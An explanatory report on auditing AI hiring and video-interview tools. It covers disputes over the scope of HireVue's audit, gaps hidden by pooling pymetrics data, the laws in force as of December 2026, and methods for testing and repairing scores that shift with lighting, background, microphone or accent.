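Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, criticised the audit and HireVue's use of it in a Fast Company essay, which *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021) reposted. He pointed out that the audit had not covered HireVue's most criticised products, those that analysed faces or predicted job performance. In his view, HireVue used a partial quotation and misleading phrasing in its press release to suggest that all its assessments were free of bias. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that such marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

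HireVue did not answer Engler before he published, but it replied to The Markup that the report was public and that the press release had specified the scenario. The report was public, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to download it, as VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* also noted, and Engler said the terms prevented him from quoting it. The press release did name early-career hiring, but HireVue called it "a representative use case", while ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. Zuloaga defended HireVue's description by saying that the assessment overlapped substantially with the ones most candidates took.

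Engler and Zuloaga also disagree about who wanted such a narrow audit. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. Zuloaga said HireVue was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case. The report says only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case. O'Neil declined to comment to either publication.

Engler's larger concern was that auditors have little reason to be strict with a client who pays them. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turned her down because their lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they couldn't fix. ORCAA gave HireVue credit for commissioning an audit that no law required, and Engler accepted that the audit might have helped the company improve.

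His criticism of the publicity seems justified. But a wider scope alone would not have uncovered something like the bookshelf effect. ORCAA could have applied the same method to every HireVue product without finding out whether a score changed with the room.

### What pooled audits of pymetrics missed

Even for race, which auditors do count, the result can depend on how they combine the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examined 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. All the applications went through pymetrics, a vendor that scores online games instead of interviews, so the study is evidence about audits and not about video.

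The applications were made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of people picked at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

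Researchers from pymetrics previously pooled all the applications and found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap in the pooled data, where White applicants had the highest selection rate of the four groups studied, 58.3%. When they examined each position separately, they did find gaps large enough to fail the rule.

| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
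|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Missing recommendations | 29,320 | 11,513 |

The last row shows how many more applications pymetrics would have recommended if it had selected the group at the same rate as the most-selected group in the positions with adverse impact.

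Pooling hides such gaps because a position that favours a group can offset one that disadvantages it. Suppose 100 white and 100 Asian people apply for each of two jobs. The model for the first job selects 60 white and 40 Asian applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. The model for the second selects 50 white and 60 Asian applicants. Together they select 110 white and 100 Asian applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.91, although the second model's selections don't help the Asian applicants who wanted the first job.

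The study probably undercounts the positions with adverse impact. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They also corrected for testing many positions at once, since some would show it by chance. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact rises to 8.5% for Asian applicants and 17.6% for Black applicants.

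However, the researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether the models were valid or whether pymetrics could have met the employers' needs with a fairer alternative. The 40,833 missing recommendations therefore measure how unequal the outcomes were, but they are not proven mistakes.

An earlier study, which pymetrics funded, examined seven of its models and found that the company had constrained their training to avoid adverse impact. The applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics tested its models, so a model could pass its test before release and still have an adverse impact in use.

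The researchers also followed individual applicants, which most audits don't. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one unlucky session could affect many applications. A video vendor that reused a bad recording would create a similar problem, and comparing group averages would not reveal it.

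Auditing each position separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, would have found the racial gaps in this dataset. To find an effect of lighting in a video product, an auditor would also need to know how well lit each video was, or change the lighting and score the video again.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the four sets of rules below explicitly requires a vendor to vary the lighting, background or accent.

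| Law | Main requirement | Test for lighting or background? | Test for accent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly comparison of groups by sex, race and ethnicity | No | No |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Notice, explanation and consent | No | No |
| EU AI Act, emotion ban | No inference of emotions from faces or voices at work | No | No |
| EU AI Act, accuracy and robustness | Appropriate accuracy and resilience to errors | Arguably | Arguably |

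#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools, including tests for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The law allows auditors to add other tests, such as whether lighting affects a candidate's score, but employers can comply without one for lighting.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes how bias audits work. If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median and calculates what share of each group scored above it. The impact ratio is that share divided by the highest group's share. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. A change in someone's score doesn't affect the result if the score stays on the same side of the median. For example, if the median is 50 and a dark video lowers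 someone's score from 90 to 60, the audit result stays the same.

Accent can affect the ratios only through these groups. Suppose a quarter of Asian applicants have an accent that the software transcribes badly, and it puts 30% of them above the median, compared with 50% of all other applicants. The rate for Asian applicants as a whole is then

(0.25 × 30%) + (0.75 × 50%) = 45%,

and the impact ratio is 0.90. Software that only transcribes interviews falls outside the rule altogether, though a tool that scores the transcript may be covered.

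The employer must publish the ratios, but the rule sets no minimum. One of the rule's examples, an imaginary test of "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The rule also allows auditors to pool data from several employers. Earlier analyses missed the gaps at pymetrics because they pooled data this way.

Some employers may not need an audit, because the rule applies only if they rely solely on the score, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer like Retorio's customer Mark Gray, who treated the result as one of many data points, could fall outside it. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found the law had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

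HireVue hired DCI Consulting to audit its algorithms under the city's proposed rules in January 2023. HireVue says the audits covered race, gender and their combination. The introduction to a public document containing BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for Harver, another testing company, says that compliance with the audit requirements ensures the tools are "fair and unbiased". A recruiter could easily take this to mean that the scores are free of irrelevant influences, but the required calculations can't establish that.

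#### Illinois

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies specifically to recorded interviews. Before the interview, an employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse the video, explain how it works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. Applicants can have their videos deleted. If an employer relies only on AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview, it must report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state, which checks the data for signs of racial bias.

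An employer could meet these duties by explaining that the software evaluates word choice and tone of voice, without checking whether a poor microphone changes the result. A separate amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It could apply if the effect of accent on scores disadvantaged people of a particular ancestry, but it doesn't prescribe a test either.

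#### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates as well as employees. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions and voice, but not from the text of an answer alone. A score for "positive emotion" based on the face and voice, like the one Aspiring Minds developed, would probably be illegal for hiring in the EU.

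The ban may not cover personality scores, since conscientiousness is a lasting trait and not an emotion. A vendor could therefore argue that it is legal for a system to infer conscientiousness from a whole video frame, including a bookshelf in the background.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover software that evaluates job candidates, are more relevant. These systems must be appropriately accurate and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Vendors must also tell buyers about foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy. Dim rooms, background noise and unfamiliar accents are foreseeable in interviews that people record at home, so a vendor probably couldn't meet these duties without testing their effects.

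But the Act doesn't name any of these factors or limit how much a score may change. Vendors of hiring systems generally assess their own compliance, and they could measure accuracy simply as agreement with human ratings.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether vendors must comply yet depends on that postponement.

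### EPIC's complaint and US federal enforcement

On 6 November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that accused HireVue of unfair and deceptive business practices. Such a claim doesn't require a comparison of racial groups.

EPIC argued that HireVue was deceptive in saying it did not use facial recognition. EPIC's *In re HireVue* explains that the FTC had used that term for any technology that detects facial geometry or analyses expressions, and HireVue said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. EPIC also argued that secret algorithms were unfair because they harmed candidates who could neither avoid nor effectively challenge them. It further accused the company of falling short of the OECD's international AI principles, one of which is that AI should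 function appropriately in normal use and under adverse conditions. Those conditions could reasonably include poor lighting.

The FTC does not appear to have taken public action against HireVue after the complaint. The publicity may still have had some effect, since HireVue later dropped facial analysis. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the company would continue to analyse speech and intonation.

A similar complaint might now need to rely more on deception, because the FTC gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact in 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* and Appel (2026), *FTC pares back disparate impact*. Those cases challenge a practice because it harms a group, and they don't require proof of intent. Making a claim to customers without a reasonable basis can still count as deception. If a vendor advertised that appearance doesn't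 affect its scores but had never tested this, the claim might be open to challenge.

The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule may also disappear. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December. New York City's audits could continue because the city's rule contains its own formula. The federal ban on disparate impact in employment is set by statute, so the EEOC can't repeal it.

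Disability law comes closer to addressing an individual wrong score. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested rather than an impairment of speech, hearing or movement, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired ability. Someone like D.K., who has complained of disability discrimination, can rely on this requirement without showing that deaf applicants as a group have a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's. A hearing applicant whose score is wrong because of a cheap microphone has no comparable protection.

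## Tests that would find a spurious feature, and what can be repaired

Anyone who can submit recordings and read the scores can find out whether a cheap microphone changes them. The most direct method is a paired test, which compares the scores of two versions of a recording that differ in a single factor. BR's journalists tested Retorio this way, but a difference between two scores is hard to interpret unless the tester also knows how much the score varies when nothing changes.

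### A paired test in three steps

The tester starts by submitting the same file several times. Any difference between the scores is noise from the software. Each submission should come from a new account, in case the system stores results. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Humantic AI, which predicts personality from CVs and social media. Once the software had linked an email address to a LinkedIn profile, it returned the same personality scores whenever that address appeared, even on an otherwise blank CV. A tester who reused the address could have mistaken this for perfect consistency.

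Next, the same person answers the same questions again in the same room with the same equipment. The scores will also vary with small differences in pace or expression. This ordinary variation is the right baseline for testing any factor that requires a new recording.

Only then does the tester alter one factor:

- **Brightness and background.** Editing software can change these while leaving the speech and movements identical. The comparison file should go through the same software without the change, since saving a video again can alter its compression.
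- **Microphone.** Two microphones can record one answer at the same time, so the speech is identical.
- **Glasses.** The person can record several answers with glasses and several without, in alternating order.
- **Accent.** An actor who speaks in two accents may also change pace and rhythm, and software that converts a voice may leave traces of its own. An effect that appears with both methods is more convincing than an effect that appears with one.

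The tester should submit the altered and unaltered versions in random order over the same few days. Talenteria (2026) says it releases a new version of its product about once a month. If a tester submitted all the bright videos before an update and all the dark ones after it, a change in scores caused by the update could look like an effect of lighting.

### How many recordings a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the size of the effect and on how much the differences vary from person to person. If d is the average shift the tester wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, the approximate number is

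n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. For a shift of 3 points and a standard deviation of 10, this gives

n = 7.84 × 100 / 9 = 87.

Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many pairs. The 87 pairs should also come from 87 different people, because 87 answers from one actress would mainly show how the software scores her.

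Run-to-run noise accounts for part of the standard deviation. In Privacy International's test, Talenteria's scores for ten identical CV submissions spanned 1.73 points out of 10. For ten normally distributed scores, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56, or 5.6 points on a 100-point scale. If a video score were equally noisy, the noise in the two versions would contribute 2 × 5.6² = 63 of the 100 points of variance in the example. Scoring each version four times and averaging would cut the 63 to 16, so the test would need only 46 people. But it would take 368 submissions instead of 174, so repeated scoring makes sense only when finding people is harder than submitting files.

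Testing many factors also requires more people. Five factors and five personality traits make 25 comparisons, and at the 5% level chance alone would produce about one significant result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 25, so each result must be significant at the 0.2% level. This raises the number of people needed from 87 to about 172.

### Why flipped decisions matter

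Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 and an employer shortlists the top 30%. The cutoff is then about 8 points above the average. The best candidate would stay on the shortlist after a 10-point drop. A candidate at the 75th percentile is 10 points above average, so the same drop takes that candidate to about the 50th percentile and off the shortlist.

Score changes that average to zero can affect more people than a small drop for everyone. If a dark picture lowered every score by 3 points and the cutoff stayed the same, about 7% of candidates would lose their place on the shortlist. If instead the average change were zero but individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 19% of decisions would flip, half in each direction, assuming normally distributed scores. Nearly a third of the people shortlisted with one version of their video would miss out with the other.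 A test of the average shift would not detect this, however many recordings it used.

Testers should therefore also report the share of decisions that flip, next to the share that flip when they resubmit identical files. With a cutoff of 6 on Talenteria, two of Privacy International's ten identical legal officer applications should have gone to the reject folder and the other eight advanced. Of the 45 pairs, 16 (36%) would have had different outcomes. But the filter malfunctioned and left both low-scoring applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7.

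Chen and Xiao (2026) measured flips on a larger scale in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They created 102 fictitious candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in up to five forms with the same facts, such as bullet points, prose, or text with the kind of errors software makes when extracting it from a document. Language models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. The most accurate model, a version of Llama 3.1, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of cases, but 29.6% of its comparisons gave a different result when only the presentation changed.

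Some of those flips may be minor, because the researchers also counted a change from a tie to a narrow lead. They tested small, open models, so a vendor's system might do better. Stability alone also isn't enough. A simple word-matching program in the study flipped only 4% of its decisions but ranked the stronger candidate higher just 49% of the time.

A comparison of averages can miss effects in speech too. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, accent had no significant effect on 2,880 individual helpfulness scores pooled across three models, but replies to Eastern European speakers lost most of their direct comparisons.

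### Stability audits

Rhea and colleagues, including Hilke Schellmann, the reporter who had given the German interviews, developed a general procedure for this kind of test. The auditor first identifies an assumption behind the product. For example, if software ranks a candidate with a PDF CV against one with a plain-text CV, its makers must be assuming that the file format doesn't matter. The auditor then changes the format, keeps everything else as constant as possible and correlates the two sets of scores. For decisions about individuals, the researchers adopted a standard from psychological testing that requires a correlation of at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

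The researchers applied the procedure to Humantic AI and a similar product, Crystal, using the CVs and social media profiles of 94 graduate students at New York University. Crystal's scores for PDF and plain-text versions of the same CVs correlated at only 0.82 for dominance and 0.83 for influence. For two people, the steadiness score was about 60 with the PDF and 30 with the plain text, and for two others it was the other way round. The median scores hardly changed, so comparing averages would have missed these differences.

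Run-to-run noise can't explain the differences, because Crystal returned identical scores when the researchers resubmitted the same text, both immediately and a month later. But they had scored the PDFs four months before the plain text, so a software update in between could explain the differences.

Even the 0.90 standard is fairly lenient. In the shortlist example, a correlation of 0.90 between two versions would still flip about 12% of decisions. The standard deviation of 10 in that example corresponds to a correlation of 0.78, which would fail the standard.

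Neither product scored video, and the audit didn't track hiring decisions. The procedure would also work for video if auditors varied the lighting or microphone instead of the file format.

### Generated faces

Some factors can't be varied by re-recording. *Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) instead changed the apparent sex, ethnicity or age of people in the ChaLearn clips and compared the scores before and after. Mujtaba and Mahapatra tested their own model, but the method requires only submitting videos and reading scores, so others could use it on a commercial product.

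Their software converted the face in each frame into a list of numbers that an image generator, StyleGAN2, could use to redraw it. Shifting these numbers in a direction that the software associated with age, for instance, made the face look younger. As a control, the researchers also redrew the faces without shifting the numbers, which made the model's predictions only slightly less accurate.

They then selected the 200 people with the highest interview scores from a model that used only faces. Men's selection rate was 0.29 times the women's. After they edited the men's images to make them look like women, it was 3.3 times the women's. If apparent sex had been the only difference between the groups and the only thing the edit changed, the ratio should have ended near 1.

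The men may have differed from the women in other ways that helped them, or the edit may have changed more than their apparent sex, for example by smoothing the skin or widening a smile. The researchers also corrected the image quality after each edit. If the control faces didn't get the same correction, cleaner pictures could explain part of the rise.

The researchers checked the edits with a separate model, which recognised 85% of the men as men before the edit and 23% afterwards. For African American people, the figure fell only from 92% to 68%. Most of those edits therefore failed to change the model's classification, and the test may have understated the effect of ethnicity. This check doesn't show that everything else in the picture stayed the same, so a tester could also measure smiles, brightness and sharpness before and after the edit, and discard clips in which they changed.

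Ordinary editing is better than an image generator for testing the effect of a bookshelf or dim light. A generator trained on many images of older people in glasses may add wrinkles when it adds glasses. A tester who replaces the background with ordinary editing can confirm that every pixel of the face is unchanged.

### Who could run these tests

| Tester | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
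| Vendor | Already has the model and training data | Can keep bad results private |
| Employer | Test account, raw scores, volunteers | Can't see why a score changed |
| Auditor | Large-scale scoring with a fixed version of the model | The client usually sets the scope |
| Journalist or researcher | Trial or paid account, volunteers | Cost, updates, vendor may notice |

People outside the vendor can establish that an effect exists, though only the vendor can easily trace its cause. According to Bayerischer Rundfunk's guide, experiments are often the only way for journalists to examine such systems.

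An audit needn't be expensive. Rhea and colleagues paid about $3,000 for access to the two products they audited, and Privacy International used free trials. But Humantic AI noticed Rhea and colleagues' audit within a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, which meant giving up possible access to the model and its data. They had no reason to think the company had changed its software in response to the audit, but they couldn't rule it out.

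An employer is well placed to run a paired test because it already has an account and can ask its own staff to record answers. Few employers seem to run any such test. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports that many of the employers the ICO spoke to hadn't fully assessed the fairness of their automated recruitment. Regulators can also examine vendors. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* covered software that predicts personality from language, tone and content in video interviews, but left out systems that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions.

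### Removing the picture or the room

If a test finds that glasses, lighting or a bookshelf changes the score, the surest repair is to stop giving the model the picture, as HireVue did. *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured what a research system loses without the picture, using 2,011 interview answers from over 300 people.

| Input | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Picture, sound and text | 0.541 |
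| Without picture | 0.490 |
| Without sound | 0.458 |
| Without text | 0.439 |

Removing the picture reduced agreement with the raters the least, by 0.05. Only about a tenth of the participants were in the test set, so that loss could partly be chance. If the raters had rewarded attractive rooms, losing some of that agreement would be an improvement.

A model given only a transcript can still respond to the way people express themselves. In *Invisible Filters*, GPT-4o gave 100 transcripts of Indian job interviews lower scores than 100 British ones on all four measures tested. Different people gave different answers, so this doesn't prove that the model misjudged anyone, but it does show that removing the picture and sound doesn't eliminate such gaps.

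A vendor that wants to keep using the face can crop out the room or replace it with a plain background. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. For the ChaLearn interview rating, Mujtaba and Mahapatra's face-only model scored 0.911 on the contest's measure, compared with 0.913 for a model that also used the room, sound and words. But the face-only model had a wider selection gap between men and women. Cropping also doesn't help people whose glasses or lighting affect their scores.

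Blurring removes less, since the colours and brightness of the room remain. The software must find the person's outline, and in dim light it may blur part of a headscarf or leave a piece of the shelf visible. The vendor should blur the training videos too, or real interviews will be the first time the model is used on blurred rooms. Scott and Roulin found no effect of blurring on human raters, but a model might respond differently.

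### Training on altered copies

A vendor can also add copies of each training video with a different background or brightness but the same rating. Each answer and its rating then appear with many backgrounds and brightness levels, so these features become less useful for predicting the rating.

The tidy-room example shows how many copies this takes. With biased labels, the best model was 0.48X + 0.66B, where X is behaviour and B is the background. Suppose the vendor adds one copy of every video with a randomly chosen background. In the copies, the background has no connection with behaviour or with the label, so across the whole training set its covariance with behaviour falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and its covariance with the label from 0.8 to 0.4. The equations become

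2a + 0.15b = 1.15

0.15a + b = 0.4

and the solution is

score = 0.55X + 0.32B.

One copy therefore only halves the weight on the room. With nine copies of each video, the weight falls to 0.06.

This works even though the raters were biased, because each copy keeps the rating its original received. But the repaired model will score lower on the vendor's usual test, because its correlation with the biased ratings falls from 0.83 towards 0.65 as its weight on the room approaches zero.

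Real models are more complicated than this one, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports that further training helped them too. The method covers only factors that the developers thought of and can imitate convincingly. A model trained on artificially darkened videos may still misread the grainy picture that a cheap camera produces in a dark room.

### Checking the language and the transcript

A language check could have stopped Schellmann's German answers before any model scored them. A vendor can also send low-confidence transcripts to a person for review.

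An average confidence value can hide the error that matters most. If 99 words in an answer have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.20, the average is 0.94. Flagging individual words would catch that error, but might miss a plausible mistake such as "agreed on no plan". A confidence check will probably flag people with unfamiliar accents more often, so it helps them only if the person who takes over judges them fairly and promptly.

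Transcripts typed by people avoid most recognition errors, though typists also mishear unfamiliar accents. The main drawback is time, because typing usually takes several times as long as listening. If 10,000 applicants each record six two-minute answers, they produce 2,000 hours of speech. Hickman and colleagues' comparison of human and automatic transcripts suggests that switching to human transcripts would hardly change most groups' average scores. An employer could therefore reserve them for doubtful recordings, candidates near the cutoff and anyone who asks, which would include many deaf applicants.

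### Declining to score

Sometimes the best repair is to give no score. The software can warn candidates about a crackling microphone before they start, let them record again, and refer them to a person if that fails. The extra work is manageable when few recordings are affected. If an employer has 10,000 applicants and the software refers 5% of them, spending ten minutes on each referred applicant takes a reviewer about 83 hours.

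Deciding which scores to withhold is harder. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested one rule on synthetic interview answers. A language model wrote each answer in three styles with the same intended content. If the three versions passed a check for equivalence, the system made a recommendation only when all three led to the same decision.

In the final test of 216 answers, the rule withheld 11 recommendations. Ten of them agreed with the reference judgement, so the rule mostly withheld recommendations that looked right. It did better on an earlier set of 216 answers, where 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld disagreed with the reference. The reference judgements came mostly from AI, so these figures don't measure how often the rule would prevent a real mistake.

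A vendor could apply a similar rule to recordings by scoring each video as submitted and again in slightly brighter and slightly darker versions, then referring the candidate to a human reviewer if the decision changes. This would triple the scoring cost and would mostly affect candidates near the cutoff.

### Human review

Vendors often present human review as a catch-all safeguard. Talenteria told Privacy International that recruiters can now override its match scores, which they couldn't do during the test. That is an improvement, but Privacy International points out that the software's score still comes first.

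Explanations may not reveal the error either. The *E-AVI* system lists timestamped observations to support its scores, and two annotators judged 81% of these fully supported by the recordings. But the system also scores the recording through a second route that produces no readable observations. The rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.541 to 0.435 when Wang and colleagues removed the observations, and to 0.261 when they removed the second route. A bookshelf could affect the score through that route without appearing in the list.

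Reviewers can also be influenced by the same things as the original raters, so a recruiter who watches a video with crackling audio may agree with a score that the crackle has lowered. Reviewers would avoid much of this influence if they read a corrected transcript before seeing the score.

The ICO found that employers struggled to combine efficiency with meaningful human involvement, most noticeably when rejecting candidates. Some employers may wrongly believe that their software only supports decisions when it is making them. Reviewing every rejection would use up most of the time the software saves, but an employer can review a random sample. If a recruiter reads the transcripts of 100 randomly chosen rejected candidates without seeing their scores and would have advanced 10 of them, the recruiter would probably have advanced between 5% and 18% of all rejected candidates.
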